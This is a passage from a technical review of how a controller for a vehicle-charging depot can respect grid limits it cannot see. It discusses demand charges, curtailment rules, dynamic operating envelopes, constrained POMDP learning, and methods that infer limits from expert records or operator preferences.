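The monthly peak has the longest memory. *Joint Price and Power MPC for Peak Power Reduction* (2025), which designs a controller for workplace vehicle charging, tracks a running peak from the start of each billing month. If Pₜ is the highest load so far and K is the rate per kilowatt, then:

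Pₜ = max(Pₜ₋₁, Lₜ), and the charge for the month is K × P at the end of the month

In practice Lₜ would be the load on the depot's own meter, but for simplicity the example still uses the transformer's load. Once the load has reached 120 kW on the third of the month, another hour at 120 kW on the 17th adds nothing to this charge, while an hour at 121 kW adds K. The cost of an action therefore depends on the highest load so far that month, so the controller needs this running peak in its state. *CONSENT* (2026), a scheme for vehicles that exchange power with a building, avoids tracking the running peak by minimising each day's peak separately. The paper shows that this also minimises the monthly peak, provided no vehicle stays overnight. It can still be wasteful, because after a high peak early in the month a depot could use that much power again without raising the charge.

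Learning to manage a demand charge is difficult. Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando (2026), in *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?*, simulated an office cooling plant with a tank of chilled water. The demand charge was 20 Australian dollars per kW per month, scaled down to one week and applied to the week's highest hourly load. Every hour, a learned controller decided how fast to fill or empty the tank. The plant's load peaked at 275 kW under this controller, compared with 279 kW without a tank and 209 kW under a hand-tuned rule. Zhao and colleagues explain that a single hour sets the charge, and that the controller did not learn to connect its earlier decisions with that hour in 100,000 training steps.

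The learned controller nevertheless had the lower bill, because it filled the tank at midday, when electricity was cheap. It saved 7.8% compared with having no tank, while the rule saved 6.3%. The controller from a second training run saved only 4.0%, so the ranking is uncertain. A schedule calculated with perfect knowledge of future load and weather saved 17.4%, with a peak of 236 kW. The lowest peak does not necessarily give the lowest bill under a demand charge.

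### What the customer is told

Of the instruments below, demand charges put a price on peak demand, and the others mostly set a limit for each interval, which the operator can change. None of them gives the customer a budget for average excess. They differ in how much warning the customer gets.

With a demand charge, the customer knows the rate in advance and can track its own peak. A higher peak raises the bill but is not a breach. At Zhao and colleagues' rate, raising the month's peak from 100 to 120 kW would cost AUD 400, whether the load stayed there for one hour or fifty. Wholesale transmission charges in Texas are harder to predict because they are based on demand at four "coincident peaks", the moments of highest load on the whole grid in each of the four summer months. A site's charge therefore depends on when everybody else uses power, and nobody can be certain which moment counts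 until the month is over. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* orders the state's utility commission to review this method and consider alternatives, such as using more seasonal peaks.

A flexible connection agreement lets a customer connect where the network cannot always carry the customer's full load, if the customer accepts a lower limit when network capacity is short. *Coordinated Dynamic Operating Envelopes for Network-Admissible Flexibility at the Grid Edge* (Jalilian, Deka and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to Great Britain and Ireland, where early schemes connected renewable generators under export limits that followed network conditions. The constraint is Lₜ ≤ dₜ, and the operator supplies the limit dₜ while the network is running. If the operator detects a breach, it can apply the remedies or penalties that the contract and the regulator allow. A designer therefore has to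 check the individual agreement for the consequences of a breach.

Section 14a of Germany's Energy Industry Act applies to devices as small as a single private charge point or heat pump. Under the regulator's rules, in force since January 2024, the distribution operator may temporarily reduce such a device's power when the local network is at risk of overload. The operator must leave the device at least 4.2 kW, and the customer pays lower network charges in return. A controller that cannot predict the reductions can therefore plan for 4.2 kW as the worst case and use any additional power when it is available.

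The Texas act covers much larger customers. Its connection standards apply to new or expanded sites above 75 MW, unless the commission chooses a lower figure. As Utility Dive reported when the governor signed it, the act combines compulsory curtailment with a voluntary programme. The amount of notice varies between its provisions:

- In the voluntary programme, the grid operator pays large sites to reduce demand before an expected emergency. It must give them at least 24 hours' notice, and they stay curtailed until the emergency ends or they can safely resume.
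- Sites whose backup generators can cover at least half of their demand may receive an order to start them or cut their load. The grid operator must first use nearly all the reserves it can buy on the market, and the act requires only "reasonable notice".
- When the operator has to disconnect customers to protect the grid, most sites that connected at transmission voltage after 31 December 2025 must be open to curtailment. The local utility has to confer with the customer "to the extent feasible", but the provision sets no minimum notice.

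None of these provisions sets its own fine. The act relies on equipment to enforce compulsory disconnections, and the utility's protocol must provide for that equipment before the site connects. If a controller ignored a disconnection order, the site might therefore lose power rather than pay a penalty. The formula Lₜ ≤ dₜ fits all three cases, but a data centre can reschedule its work if it has a day's notice and may have to stop abruptly if it has none.

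PJM, which operates the transmission grid across much of the eastern United States, decided in January that new large loads could either bring their own new generation or accept "connect and manage" (PJM, 2026). Under the second option, PJM would curtail them before calling on emergency demand response, the reductions that other customers have agreed to make in a crisis. Advanced Energy United, a trade association, says curtailment notices would go to the companies that supply the load and to the owners of the transmission lines. If so, a data centre would depend on one of them to forward the notice. PJM told its federal regulator that the scheme would follow a further stakeholder process, so in January a data centre could know its place in the order of curtailment but could not treat terms such as the notice period or the cost of a breach as final.

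### Turning a network limit into a published one

Each of these arrangements still leaves the customer guessing about the network. A *dynamic operating envelope* reduces the guesswork by giving each customer import and export limits for its own connection, which the network operator calculates and updates as conditions change. If the operator expects the depot's neighbours to draw 35 kW behind a 100 kW transformer, it can send the depot an import limit of 65 kW. The depot can compare that figure with its own meter without knowing the neighbours' load or the transformer's limit.

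The alternative to an operating envelope is a fixed limit, such as the 5 kW export cap that several Australian distribution companies have imposed. *Prosumer-Centric Flexible Dynamic Operating Envelopes for Low-Voltage Distribution Networks* (Mishra, Hota and colleagues, 2026) describes how an envelope replaces the fixed limit. Before each interval, every customer forecasts its consumption and solar output and reports how much power it wants to exchange with the grid. An aggregator, a company acting for many customers, passes these requests to the operator, which calculates the limits and sends them back. If actual consumption and sunshine differ from the forecast, each customer adjusts its battery use to stay within the limits, or cuts its load or solar output if that is not enough.

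These limits hold only for the current interval. A depot deciding at six o'clock whether to postpone charging until nine would have the limit for six but not for nine.

The operator finds the limits by solving an optimisation problem. *Allocation of Dynamic Operating Envelopes in Radial Distribution Networks* (de Carvalho, Capitanescu and colleagues, 2026) sets up the problem as maximising the total extra power that customers may draw while keeping the transformer within its rating and every voltage within its range. The operator repeats the calculation about every 15 minutes with new measurements and forecasts.

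The result is conservative when customers act independently. Suppose the depot and the bakery can safely use 60 kW between them, in any split. Separate limits have to be safe for every combination of use they allow, so the operator might give the depot 40 kW and the bakery 20 kW. When the bakery closes, its 20 kW goes unused until the operator sends new limits. Jalilian and colleagues estimated that letting 30% of customers coordinate widened the total range of permitted power by about 25% on a standard test network. On a network with 3,589 nodes, coordinating 20 customers widened it by about 43%.

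Mishra and colleagues point out that in many schemes the limit never exceeds what the customer requested. If the vans then need more energy than the depot forecast, it has to limit charging even when the network has room. This gives the depot a reason to request more than it expects to use. Mishra and colleagues propose limits on both sides of the requested amount, which leave some room for forecast errors.

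An envelope's accuracy also depends on the operator's model of the network. De Carvalho and colleagues tested a network with two customer locations in which voltage was the binding constraint. A simplified linear model, which ignores line losses, allowed 32.8 kW of extra import, while the full model allowed 30.4 kW. A customer who used all of the larger envelope would have exceeded the true limit while following instructions. In both models, all the extra import went to the location nearer the substation. When the transformer was the binding constraint instead, the linear model had many equally good solutions. The split between the two locations then depended on the software's solution method, so a customer's limit could change for a reason unrelated to the network.

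Forecasts are another source of error. If the depot's neighbours draw 45 kW instead of the expected 35 kW, a depot at its 65 kW limit brings the transformer's load to 110 kW. The depot has complied fully, and the mistake is in the operator's forecast. Jalilian and colleagues describe several methods that operators use. Some ignore forecast errors and recalculate often, in one case every five minutes, while others keep some capacity in reserve. A larger reserve protects the transformer better but leaves the depot with less power on days when the forecast was right.

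Quessongo and colleagues examined how envelopes perform under such errors. They fixed export limits for a simulated network with solar panels, wind turbines and batteries, then drew 1,000 days from six kinds of operating conditions and added random errors to load, sun and wind. No voltage left its permitted range, but 32.8% of the days needed emergency cuts in demand when all six conditions were equally likely. That rose to 73.2% when two stressful conditions with high demand made up 80% of the probability. An operator that counted only voltage violations would have missed these cuts. A limit on exports can do little about excessive demand, so the cuts do not mean that the envelopes were badly calculated.

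## What can be guaranteed when the controller sees only part of the state?

Suppose the operator sets each evening's limit at 70 kW with probability 0.1 and at 100 kW otherwise, and the controller must choose the transformer's total load without any measurement that indicates which limit applies. If it may never break the limit, it can draw only 70 kW. If it may break the limit on up to 5% of evenings, it can draw 100 kW on a randomly chosen half of them and 70 kW on the rest. It then averages 85 kW and breaks the limit on 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% of evenings. A controller that observes the limit averages 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 70 = 97 kW and never breaks it.

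Without the random choice, the controller would have to stay at 70 kW every evening even under the 5% cap, because any fixed load above 70 kW breaks the limit on 10% of evenings. Hogewind and colleagues also note that a policy without randomness may fall short of the best one in a CPOMDP. By contrast, a cap of 1.5 kW on the average excess would allow a steady 85 kW, which exceeds the limit by 15 kW on 10% of evenings (0.1 × 15 = 1.5).

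A noisy signal helps under only one of these rules, the 5% cap. The voltmeter in the earlier belief example reads low 60% of the time when the limit is 70 kW and 15% of the time when it is 100 kW. Under the cap, the best policy draws 100 kW after every normal reading and after one in six low readings, which averages about 95 kW. Under the zero-violation rule, the voltmeter doesn't help, because a normal reading makes a 70 kW limit less likely but doesn't rule it out.

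| What the controller knows | Average load if it may never break the limit | Average load if it may break the limit on 5% of evenings |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about tonight | 70 kW | 85 kW |
| One voltmeter reading | 70 kW | 95 kW |
| The limit | 97 kW | 98.5 kW |

A policy can respond only to what the controller has observed. If a 100 kW limit and a lower one produce the same observations, the controller draws 100 kW with the same probability under both. That probability must be 1 to make full use of the higher limit and 0 to comply fully with the lower one, so no policy can do both, however much data or computing power goes into training it.

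### Finding the best policy is also hard

The best policy for the available information can be very hard to find when the controller has to make more than one decision. If the depot's controller receives one of two voltmeter readings and picks one of four charging levels every 15 minutes, each step has eight possible combinations of reading and charging level. After ten steps there are more than a billion possible histories, and the best action may depend on which one occurred.

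*Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) reviews known results on planning, where the designer has a complete model and only needs to compute a policy. Computing the best policy is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Finding a policy within a fixed distance of the best is still hard. For processes that run forever with discounted rewards, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some policy reaches a given value.

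A controller that has to learn the model also faces a shortage of data. Jin, Kakade and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs*, proved that for any learning algorithm, some problem with only a few states and observations takes on the order of A^(H−1) samples to learn, where A is the number of actions and H is the number of steps. With four charging levels, that is about 262,000 samples for ten steps and about 10⁵⁷ for a day of 96 steps.

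These problems resemble combination locks. In a version from *Near-Optimal Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Partial Online State Information* (2023), the best policy is a secret sequence of actions and the observations carry no information, so the learner can only try sequences and see the reward at the end. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) describes such cases as pathological. Constraints add further difficulty. *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs* (2022) notes that finding the best deterministic policy in a CMDP is NP-hard even when the state is visible and there are only two steps.

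These results all concern worst cases, so researchers look for assumptions that rule those cases out. Golowich and colleagues assume that observations are at least somewhat informative. For any two beliefs about the hidden state, the resulting probability distributions over observations must differ by at least a fixed fraction of the difference between the beliefs. For the voltmeter and the two limits, the fraction is 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45. Under this assumption, their planning algorithm has a running time that grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. The assumption requires at least as many possible observations as hidden states. It fails if the neighbours' load is also hidden, because there are then four combinations of load and limit but only two possible readings.

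*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) makes a weaker assumption, that some rule can guess the state from one observation and be right with at least a fixed probability, whatever the state is. Guessing 70 kW after a low reading and 100 kW after a normal one is right at least 60% of the time. The chance that ten such guesses in a row are all wrong is at most 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. The controller cannot tell which guesses were right, so the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over how long ago the last correct guess occurred.

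Planning can be easy even when the controller does not know the limit. With no signal, a coin toss between the two limits is right half the time, so the depot still meets Dobson and colleagues' condition. A computer can therefore quickly find the best compliant policy, which draws 70 kW.

### Replacing the history with a window

Neither of these planning algorithms handles costs or a model that the controller has to learn. Zaccaria and colleagues address both, and believe their bounds are the first for CPOMDPs to cover reward and constraint violation together after a finite amount of learning.

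The method keeps only a window of the last l actions and l + 1 observations, and treats histories that end in the same window as the same state. To compute a belief for each window, it starts from the initial distribution over hidden states, as if the process had begun when the window opened, and applies Bayes' rule to the window's contents. Averaging over this belief gives an expected reward, an expected cost and a probability for each next observation. The result is an ordinary CMDP with a finite number of states.

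The belief is only approximate because it ignores everything before the window. Zaccaria and colleagues therefore assume *filter stability*, which means that the influence of old information fades. If two controllers with different beliefs take the same action and receive the same observation, the distance between their beliefs must shrink to at most 1 − κ times what it was, for some κ between 0 and 1. This distance is the largest difference in the probability that the two beliefs give to any event. It is at most 1 to begin with, so after l steps it is at most (1 − κ)^l.

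Suppose that, at the depot with no signal, one controller is certain that the limit is 70 kW and another is certain that it is 100 kW. With the switching rates from the earlier belief example, the probabilities they assign to 70 kW after one step are 0.75 and 0.05, a gap of 0.70. After two steps the gap is 0.49. Here κ is 0.3. The two beliefs converge even though neither controller has learned anything about the limit, so a high κ does not indicate how well a controller can comply.

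The next step is to turn the error in the belief into an error in the total cost. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ multiplies the weight of each successive step, so the total is at most 1/(1 − γ). The belief error changes a step's expected cost by at most 2(1 − κ)^l. It also changes the probabilities of the next observation by up to the same amount, which can affect all later costs. Together these effects contribute at most 2(1 − κ)^l/(1 − γ) per step, and adding them up over discounted steps gives:

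δ(l) = 2(1 − κ)^l / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.9, the total cost is at most 10 but δ(0) is 200, so the bound is uninformative until the window is long enough to bring δ below 10. The last column of the table counts the possible windows for two readings and four charging levels.

| κ | Steps until δ < 10 | Steps until δ < 0.1 | Windows when δ < 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 11 | 17 billion |
| 0.3 | 9 | 22 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
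| 0.1 | 29 | 73 | 1.7 × 10⁶⁶ |

For the depot, 11 steps span less than three hours and 73 steps span more than 18 hours. The algorithm stores a separate entry for every window and action, so it could not run with the longer windows in the table.

### Does the depot forget fast enough?

With the voltmeter, the depot does not meet the assumption as stated, which requires every observation to shrink the gap between two controllers' probabilities. In the earlier example, a low reading raised one controller's probability for 70 kW from 0.10 to about 0.35. The same reading would have raised a probability of 0.04 to about 0.25, widening the gap from 0.06 to 0.10. Zaccaria and colleagues note that their results extend to a weaker assumption, under which the gap has to shrink only over several steps.

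*Exponential Filter Stability via Dobrushin's Coefficient* (2019) gives a test for whether old information fades. It uses two overlaps, one between the distributions of the next state from two different states and one between the distributions of readings. For the depot these are 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30 and 0.15 + 0.40 = 0.55. The test requires (1 − 0.30) × (2 − 0.55) to be below 1, and the depot narrowly fails at 1.015. With a voltmeter that revealed nothing, the overlap between readings would be 1 and the depot would pass easily at 0.70. The test is easier to pass for processes that change quickly than for ones with good sensors, and failing it does not prove that old information persists.

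*Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) analyses the same kind of window without constraints, and the depot meets its conditions. Every hidden state must be able to follow every other with a minimum probability, here 0.05, and every reading must have a minimum probability in every state, here 0.15. The guaranteed rate of forgetting is the product of these two figures and the number of states, which is only 0.015 per step. At that rate, the paper's formula gives a window of 550 readings, nearly six days, to bring the window error below 0.1. Each extra step in the window also multiplies the data required for the guarantee by more than 700. These are worst-case bounds, so a much shorter window may work well at the depot, but the bounds would not guarantee its performance.

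### Tightening the threshold

Even when a window is long enough for the bound to be useful, a policy's true cost can exceed its cost in the window model by up to δ(l). If the threshold is 2 and δ(l) is 0.1, a policy that costs exactly 2 in the model could cost 2.1 in reality. Zaccaria and colleagues therefore suggest a threshold of 1.9 in the model, so that every policy that complies in the model also complies in reality. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) also lowers the threshold when the constraint has to hold strictly, although its learner observes the state.

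Some policy has to be able to meet the lower threshold. Zaccaria and colleagues assume a *Slater condition*, under which at least one policy has a cost below the original threshold by a margin ξ, the slack. The slack also determines how much reward the tightening can sacrifice. If there is little of it, a small reduction in the threshold can rule out most of the good policies. For a threshold tightened by δ, the best reward in the window model falls short of the best reward in the original problem by at most:

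δ + 2δ / ((1 − γ)(ξ − 2δ))

With γ = 0.9, κ = 0.5 and a slack of 1, a window of 11 steps limits this loss to about 2.5 out of a maximum total reward of 10, so a window that makes the cost error small can still allow a large loss of reward. Extending the window to 15 steps lowers the limit to about 0.13.

The guarantee can apply to a depot with a budget for transformer overloads, if some policy stays within that budget with room to spare. It does not apply to a depot that may never overload its transformer, because a threshold of zero leaves no such room.

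The algorithm alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the penalty for violations. Zaccaria and colleagues' main theorem bounds two averages over the policies produced in K rounds: the shortfall in reward compared with the best policy that uses the full history, and the cost above the threshold. Both bounds combine the window error, the error in estimating costs and rewards from limited data, and the error from stopping after K rounds. This last error shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

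With a fixed window length, part of the error remains however much data the algorithm collects, and halving the rest takes roughly 16 times as many observations. This estimate assumes that the algorithm keeps exploring all the relevant windows and actions, which Zaccaria and colleagues do not prove.

### The gridworld experiments

Zaccaria and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 7 × 7 grid. The agent started in the middle of the left side and received a reward of 1 per step once it reached a goal on the opposite side. Each step in an unsafe cell added 1 to the total cost. The agent saw only one of five labels (safe, edge, near hazard, unsafe or goal), not its position. The label was random 10% of the time, and the move was random 30% of the time. The discount factor was 0.9 and the threshold on total cost was 0.692.

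| Window length l | Average reward | Average cost above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.599 | 0.682 |
| 1 | 1.885 | 0.541 |
| 2 | 2.750 | 0.331 |
| 3 | 3.175 | 0.299 |
| 4 | 3.329 | 0.237 |

These results are averages over the policies from 10,000 rounds, including the poor ones from early in training. More memory improved both reward and compliance. A planning program that knew the full model and kept a complete belief earned 3.426 at a cost of 0.684. The best policy for an agent that could see its position earned 4.162 at a cost of 0.692. Hiding the position therefore reduced the achievable reward by about 18%. Hiding the limit reduces the depot's load in a similar way.

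With a window of four steps, the algorithm's reward was within 3% of the planning program's, but its cost of 0.929 was 34% above the threshold. Some of that reward probably came from violating the constraint. Without the constraint, the planning program's reward rose to 3.898 and its cost to 1.302.

Zaccaria and colleagues did not tighten the threshold in the main runs because they did not assume that κ was known. At l = 4, subtracting δ(l) from 0.692 would have given a negative threshold unless κ was above about 0.76. The grid's κ cannot be that high, because if one agent is certain it is at the start and another is almost certain it has reached the goal, a single step leaves their beliefs nearly as far apart as before. The experiments support using a longer memory, but they do not test whether the formula for δ is accurate.

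In a separate test with l = 3, Zaccaria and colleagues lowered the threshold by hand to 0.573, 0.454 and 0.336. Lower thresholds reduced both the true cost and the reward. A designer who cannot calculate κ could choose a margin this way, but its size would then be based on the test rather than the theorem.

A table of windows is also impractical for rich observations such as camera images. Hogewind and colleagues instead train a neural network to compress the history into a short list of numbers from which it can predict the next image, reward and cost. In their tests, a policy using this summary did better than one using a truncated history, but they offer no comparable bound on the error the summary introduces.

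### What the guarantee leaves out

Zaccaria and colleagues' learner trains on the true cost, so training requires the depot's real limit, either from the operator's records or from a simulator that lowers the limit as often as the operator does. If the controller received the cost while running, it could work out the limit, since any overload cost at 90 kW means the limit is 70 kW. Jordan and Kamgarpour avoid this leak by making the reward depend only on the observation and the action.

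The designer must also know the threshold on the total cost, which here is the amount of overloading the operator permits. The kilowatt limit can remain hidden as part of the state, but if the operator has never said how much overloading it tolerates, the algorithm has no threshold to tighten.

Even when every assumption holds, the theorem limits only the average violation across policies, so large overloads under some policies can be offset by low costs under others. The last policy, which the depot would probably install, has no guarantee of its own. Discounting also gives late overloads little weight. With γ = 0.9 and quarter-hour steps, an overload six hours into the run counts only 8% as much as one at the start. Raising γ to 0.99 would make later hours count more, but with κ = 0.1 the window would have to grow from 73 to 116 steps to keep δ below 0.1.

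To prevent individual overloads, a designer can add a shield that checks each action against the hidden states the observations have not ruled out. On an evening when the observations give no indication of the limit, the shield would have to hold the transformer to 70 kW.

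## Can a controller learn a limit that nobody has stated?

The guarantees in the last section and a shield that holds the transformer to 70 kW both require the designer to know which limits are possible. If nobody has supplied those figures, the controller has to infer the limit from other evidence. The operator might send a statement each morning with the limit that applied the night before. Another depot might share charging records from years in which it always complied. Or the operator might keep its figures private but review the depot's logs and say which of two nights it prefers or whether a given night was acceptable. Researchers have built a learning method for each kind of evidence, but each method relies on an assumption that the depot would struggle to check.

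### Limits revealed after the action

A limit that arrives late is the easiest case, because the controller eventually sees the figure itself. Zuo and He average the thresholds revealed in recent episodes and calculate how far this average may lie from the true mean. In slightly adapted notation, the margin of error is:

ζ = R · √(4 ln(mSAHT/δ) / N), or R if that is smaller

R is the width of the range in which the limit can fall, and N is the number of recent samples from the same situation and action. The logarithm contains the numbers of constraints (m), states (S), actions (A), steps per episode (H) and episodes (T), along with the accepted probability that the margin is too small (δ).

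Suppose the depot picks one of four charging levels once an evening, treats all evenings alike, and knows only that the limit lies between 0 and 100 kW. For a year of evenings and a δ of 5%, the logarithm is about 10.3, and the margin after 365 evenings at the same charging level is still about 34 kW. If the operator sets 70 kW on one evening in ten and 100 kW otherwise, the average limit is 97 kW. The cautious estimate is then 97 − 34 = 63 kW, which is below the lowest limit the operator ever uses.

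The algorithm can use this pessimistic estimate, or an optimistic one that adds the margin instead of subtracting it. Zuo and He prove that, with either estimate, the total reward lost compared with the best policy and the total constraint violation each grow at most in proportion to √T, apart from logarithmic factors. Going from 100 evenings to 400 could therefore double the total violation while halving the average per evening. Algorithms that know the threshold achieve the same rate. Pessimism favours compliance and optimism favours reward. A designer can blend the two estimates, but the proofs cover only the purely pessimistic and purely optimistic versions.

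These bounds have limited value for the depot. The violation total adds up signed differences, so drawing less than the limit on one evening can cancel a breach on another. The pessimistic bound also requires a policy that meets the cautious limit with room to spare. For the first 41 evenings, no such policy exists, because the margin covers the whole range and the cautious limit is at or below zero. Finally, the estimate is of the mean threshold. A depot that learned this mean perfectly and drew 97 kW every evening would satisfy a constraint on averages but overload the transformer by 27 kW on every evening with a 70 kW limit.

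A permanent change in the limit takes time to show up in the average. The averaging window covers a fixed share of the past, so old samples eventually drop out. If the window covers the most recent half of the past and the operator changes its limits after 200 evenings, some samples from before the change stay in the average until about evening 400.

### What a compliant expert's records leave open

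If the operator never states a limit, the depot's controller can try to infer it from the behaviour of an expert who already complies. This approach is called inverse constrained reinforcement learning, which Liu and colleagues surveyed in 2024. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Malik et al., 2021) extended it to robots with many moving parts. The learner usually guesses a constraint, trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible under it, and compares the result with the expert's behaviour. If the policy earns reward by doing something the expert avoids, the learner tightens the constraint and repeats the process.

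Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) object in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* that this loop needs a lot of trial and error, during which the policy may break the real limit. Some later methods learn from fixed records instead, but those records must include behaviour from policies that may have broken the limit, and a grid operator is unlikely to let anyone collect such data on purpose.

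A controller cannot identify a limit from records of compliant behaviour alone. Suppose a second depot has never drawn more than 60 kW. Its limit may be 60 kW, or it may be 100 kW and the manager holds back to avoid a demand charge. The depot may also serve so few customers that it never needs more. The meter readings could be identical in all three cases, so more of the same readings would not identify the limit.

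Knowing what the depot was trying to achieve can narrow this down. Let x be the power it draws, d the limit and r(x) the reward. If the depot chose the best compliant x, then:

r′(x) = λ,  λ ≥ 0,  λ(x − d) = 0

These are a simple case of the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which describe the best choice under a constraint. Here r′(x) is the extra reward from one more kilowatt, and λ is the value of relaxing the limit by one kilowatt. If vans left half empty and more power would have earned €0.30 per kWh, r′(60) is positive. Then λ is also positive, and by the last condition d must equal 60 kW. If all the vans were full, more power would have earned nothing, so λ is zero and any limit of 60 kW or more fits the records.

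This inference depends on assuming the right reward, as the cautious manager's case shows. When the reward includes the demand charge, an extra kilowatt brings no net gain, so the learner correctly infers that the limit could be higher than 60 kW. If the assumed reward omits the charge, the extra kilowatt appears profitable, and the learner wrongly infers from the manager's refusal that the limit is 60 kW, when it is actually 100 kW.

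A depot looking for a single kilowatt limit has a fairly simple task, because it already knows the form of the limit. Zhang and colleagues tested limits of known form on four simulated machines, using one expert run for each. They fitted a model of how the machine moves, then searched for the limit that came closest to satisfying the KKT optimality conditions. For a quadcopter avoiding a round obstacle, they recovered the squared radius of 64 exactly. For a swimming robot, they estimated 0.048 when the true value was 0.04. Two running robots had to stay on one side of a boundary at −3, which they estimated as −2.98 for one and −2.05 for the other. The second estimate would wrongly forbid a strip about one unit wide just inside the boundary. Zhang and colleagues note that the expert data for this robot fitted the KKT conditions less well.

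### Plans the expert did not choose

When the reward is known, we can also score plans that the expert didn't follow. If the second depot charged at 60 kW all night and its vans left with half-empty batteries, charging at 65 kW would have earned more. A depot maximising that reward would have charged at 65 kW unless something prevented it, so the limit must be at least 60 kW and below 65 kW.

Zhang and colleagues turn this argument into a method for limits whose form is unknown. They calculate the value of a plan with H steps as:

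J = Σₕ γ^h r(xₕ, uₕ) + γ^H V(x_H)

Here x is the state, u the action and γ the discount factor. V is the most reward still available after the last step without breaking the limit. The formula includes V because a plan can collect more reward for an hour but leave the controller in a bad position afterwards. Zhang and colleagues prove that any plan with a higher J than the expert's own actions from the same starting point must break the limit in at least one step. Otherwise, the expert could have collected more reward by following that plan and then continuing in the best compliant way. The proof assumes that the expert behaved optimally and that the learner knows V and the effect of every action.

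In practice, the learner estimates both from the expert's records. It takes stretches of 24 steps, adds random changes to the expert's actions, simulates the results and keeps the plans that score higher. It then trains a neural network so that its average output is positive for those plans, which marks them as forbidden, and its output is at or below zero for the expert's states. Other terms in the training objective apply a version of the KKT conditions to each step of the expert's records and pull the outputs for the expert's states towards zero.

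The experiments used five tasks with simulated walking and running robots, each with a hidden limit on speed, position or joint movement. Zhang and colleagues learned the limits from about 50,000 steps of expert behaviour. ICSDICE, the main competing method, also used 200,000 steps from policies that could break the limits. Policies based on Zhang and colleagues' learned limits broke the true limit in 3 to 74 of every 1,000 steps, depending on the task, compared with 82 to 170 for ICSDICE. Zhang and colleagues' claim to use no unsafe data applies only to learning the limit, because they then trained the policies on the 200,000 steps as well, after removing those that broke the learned limit.

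They also removed parts of the method and measured what share of the 200,000 steps each version would allow.

| Robot and hidden limit | True limit | Better-scoring plans only | KKT terms only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed | 77% | 0% | 99% | 68% |
| Ant, joint movement | 63% | 0% | 89% | 53% |
| Hopper, foot angle | 45% | 0% | 59% | 24% |
| HalfCheetah, position | 51% | 0% | 39% | 36% |
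| Walker, speed | 26% | 0% | 69% | 20% |

A learner trained only on forbidden plans rejected everything. With only the KKT terms, the learned limit was too loose in four of the five tasks. The full method came closer to the true limit on average but was too tight in all five. Yet the Walker policy broke the true limit in 74 of 1,000 steps, so a learned limit can reject too much overall and still allow some states it should exclude.

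Another test replaced the known reward with one learned from examples. Averaged over the five tasks, violations rose from about 33 to about 87 per 1,000 steps. The rate fell to about 52 when the learned reward was trained to match the true reward's slope as well as its value. That correction requires the true reward, which a depot studying its neighbour's records would not have.

The method also does not help with the depot whose vans were always full. No plan above 60 kW would have benefited that depot, so the learner finds no forbidden plans. This may not matter there, but the depot's records would still not show whether a busier depot could draw 80 kW.

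### Comparing two nights

An operator who won't disclose a limit might still compare two logs and say which night caused it less trouble. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, start from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores. If the learned costs of two nights are C₁ and C₂, the probability that the operator prefers the first is:

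P = 1 / (1 + exp(C₁ − C₂))

When two nights have costs of 1 and 3, the operator prefers the lower-cost night 88% of the time. Costs of 101 and 103 give the same probability, so comparisons are enough to rank nights but not to locate the limit. The method therefore also needs each night labeled safe or unsafe, and it trains the cost to be negative for safe nights and positive for unsafe ones.

Li and colleagues show that a learned cost can rank and label every night correctly and still be too lenient. Suppose the operator accepts an average excess of up to 20 kWh a night. Nine nights have no excess and the tenth has 300 kWh, so the average is 30 kWh, which breaches the limit. A learned cost of −1 for each safe night and +2 for the bad one puts all ten on the correct side of zero. But the average learned cost is −0.7, so the controller counts as compliant. Li and colleagues argue that violations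 often come in cascades, so a few very bad runs can make up much of the true cost, and that the standard model underestimates the cost of those runs.

The proposed remedy, a "dead zone", pushes the learned cost of unsafe runs above a positive number instead of just above zero. If the cost of the bad night rose from 2 to 10, the average over the ten nights would be +0.1, and the controller would detect the breach. During policy training, the algorithm adjusts the size of the dead zone until the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the share in a new set of labels.

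The experiments test the method on simulated robots, including one that has to reach a target (Goal) and one that has to press the correct button (Button) without hitting obstacles. The table compares the method with a policy trained on the true cost, the standard preference model, and RLSF, an earlier method that uses feedback on longer stretches of behaviour to learn whether each step is safe.

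| Source of the cost | Goal: return | Goal: cost (limit 20) | Button: return | Button: cost (limit 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 23.5 | 20.7 | 9.0 | 38.3 |
| Standard preference model | 24.3 | 27.0 | 9.0 | 50.8 |
| Preference model with dead zone | 23.4 | 18.5 | 8.7 | 37.5 |
| RLSF | 5.8 | 8.2 | −2.0 | 4.3 |

The standard model's limit was too loose, and RLSF's was so tight that the robots accomplished little. Accuracy in judging runs would not have revealed the difference. On Button, the standard model was 82% accurate and the one with a dead zone was 80% accurate, yet the standard model's policy exceeded the limit by a quarter.

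Fresh labels also mattered. When Li and colleagues learned the cost only from comparisons collected in advance, the Goal policy's cost was 22.7, above the limit of 20. The full method used 20,000 queries per task, which a program answered from the true costs. The runs collected in advance also came from an agent of the type trained on the true cost. Real operators would sometimes contradict themselves, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their framework assumes consistent answers.

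### Labelling whole nights

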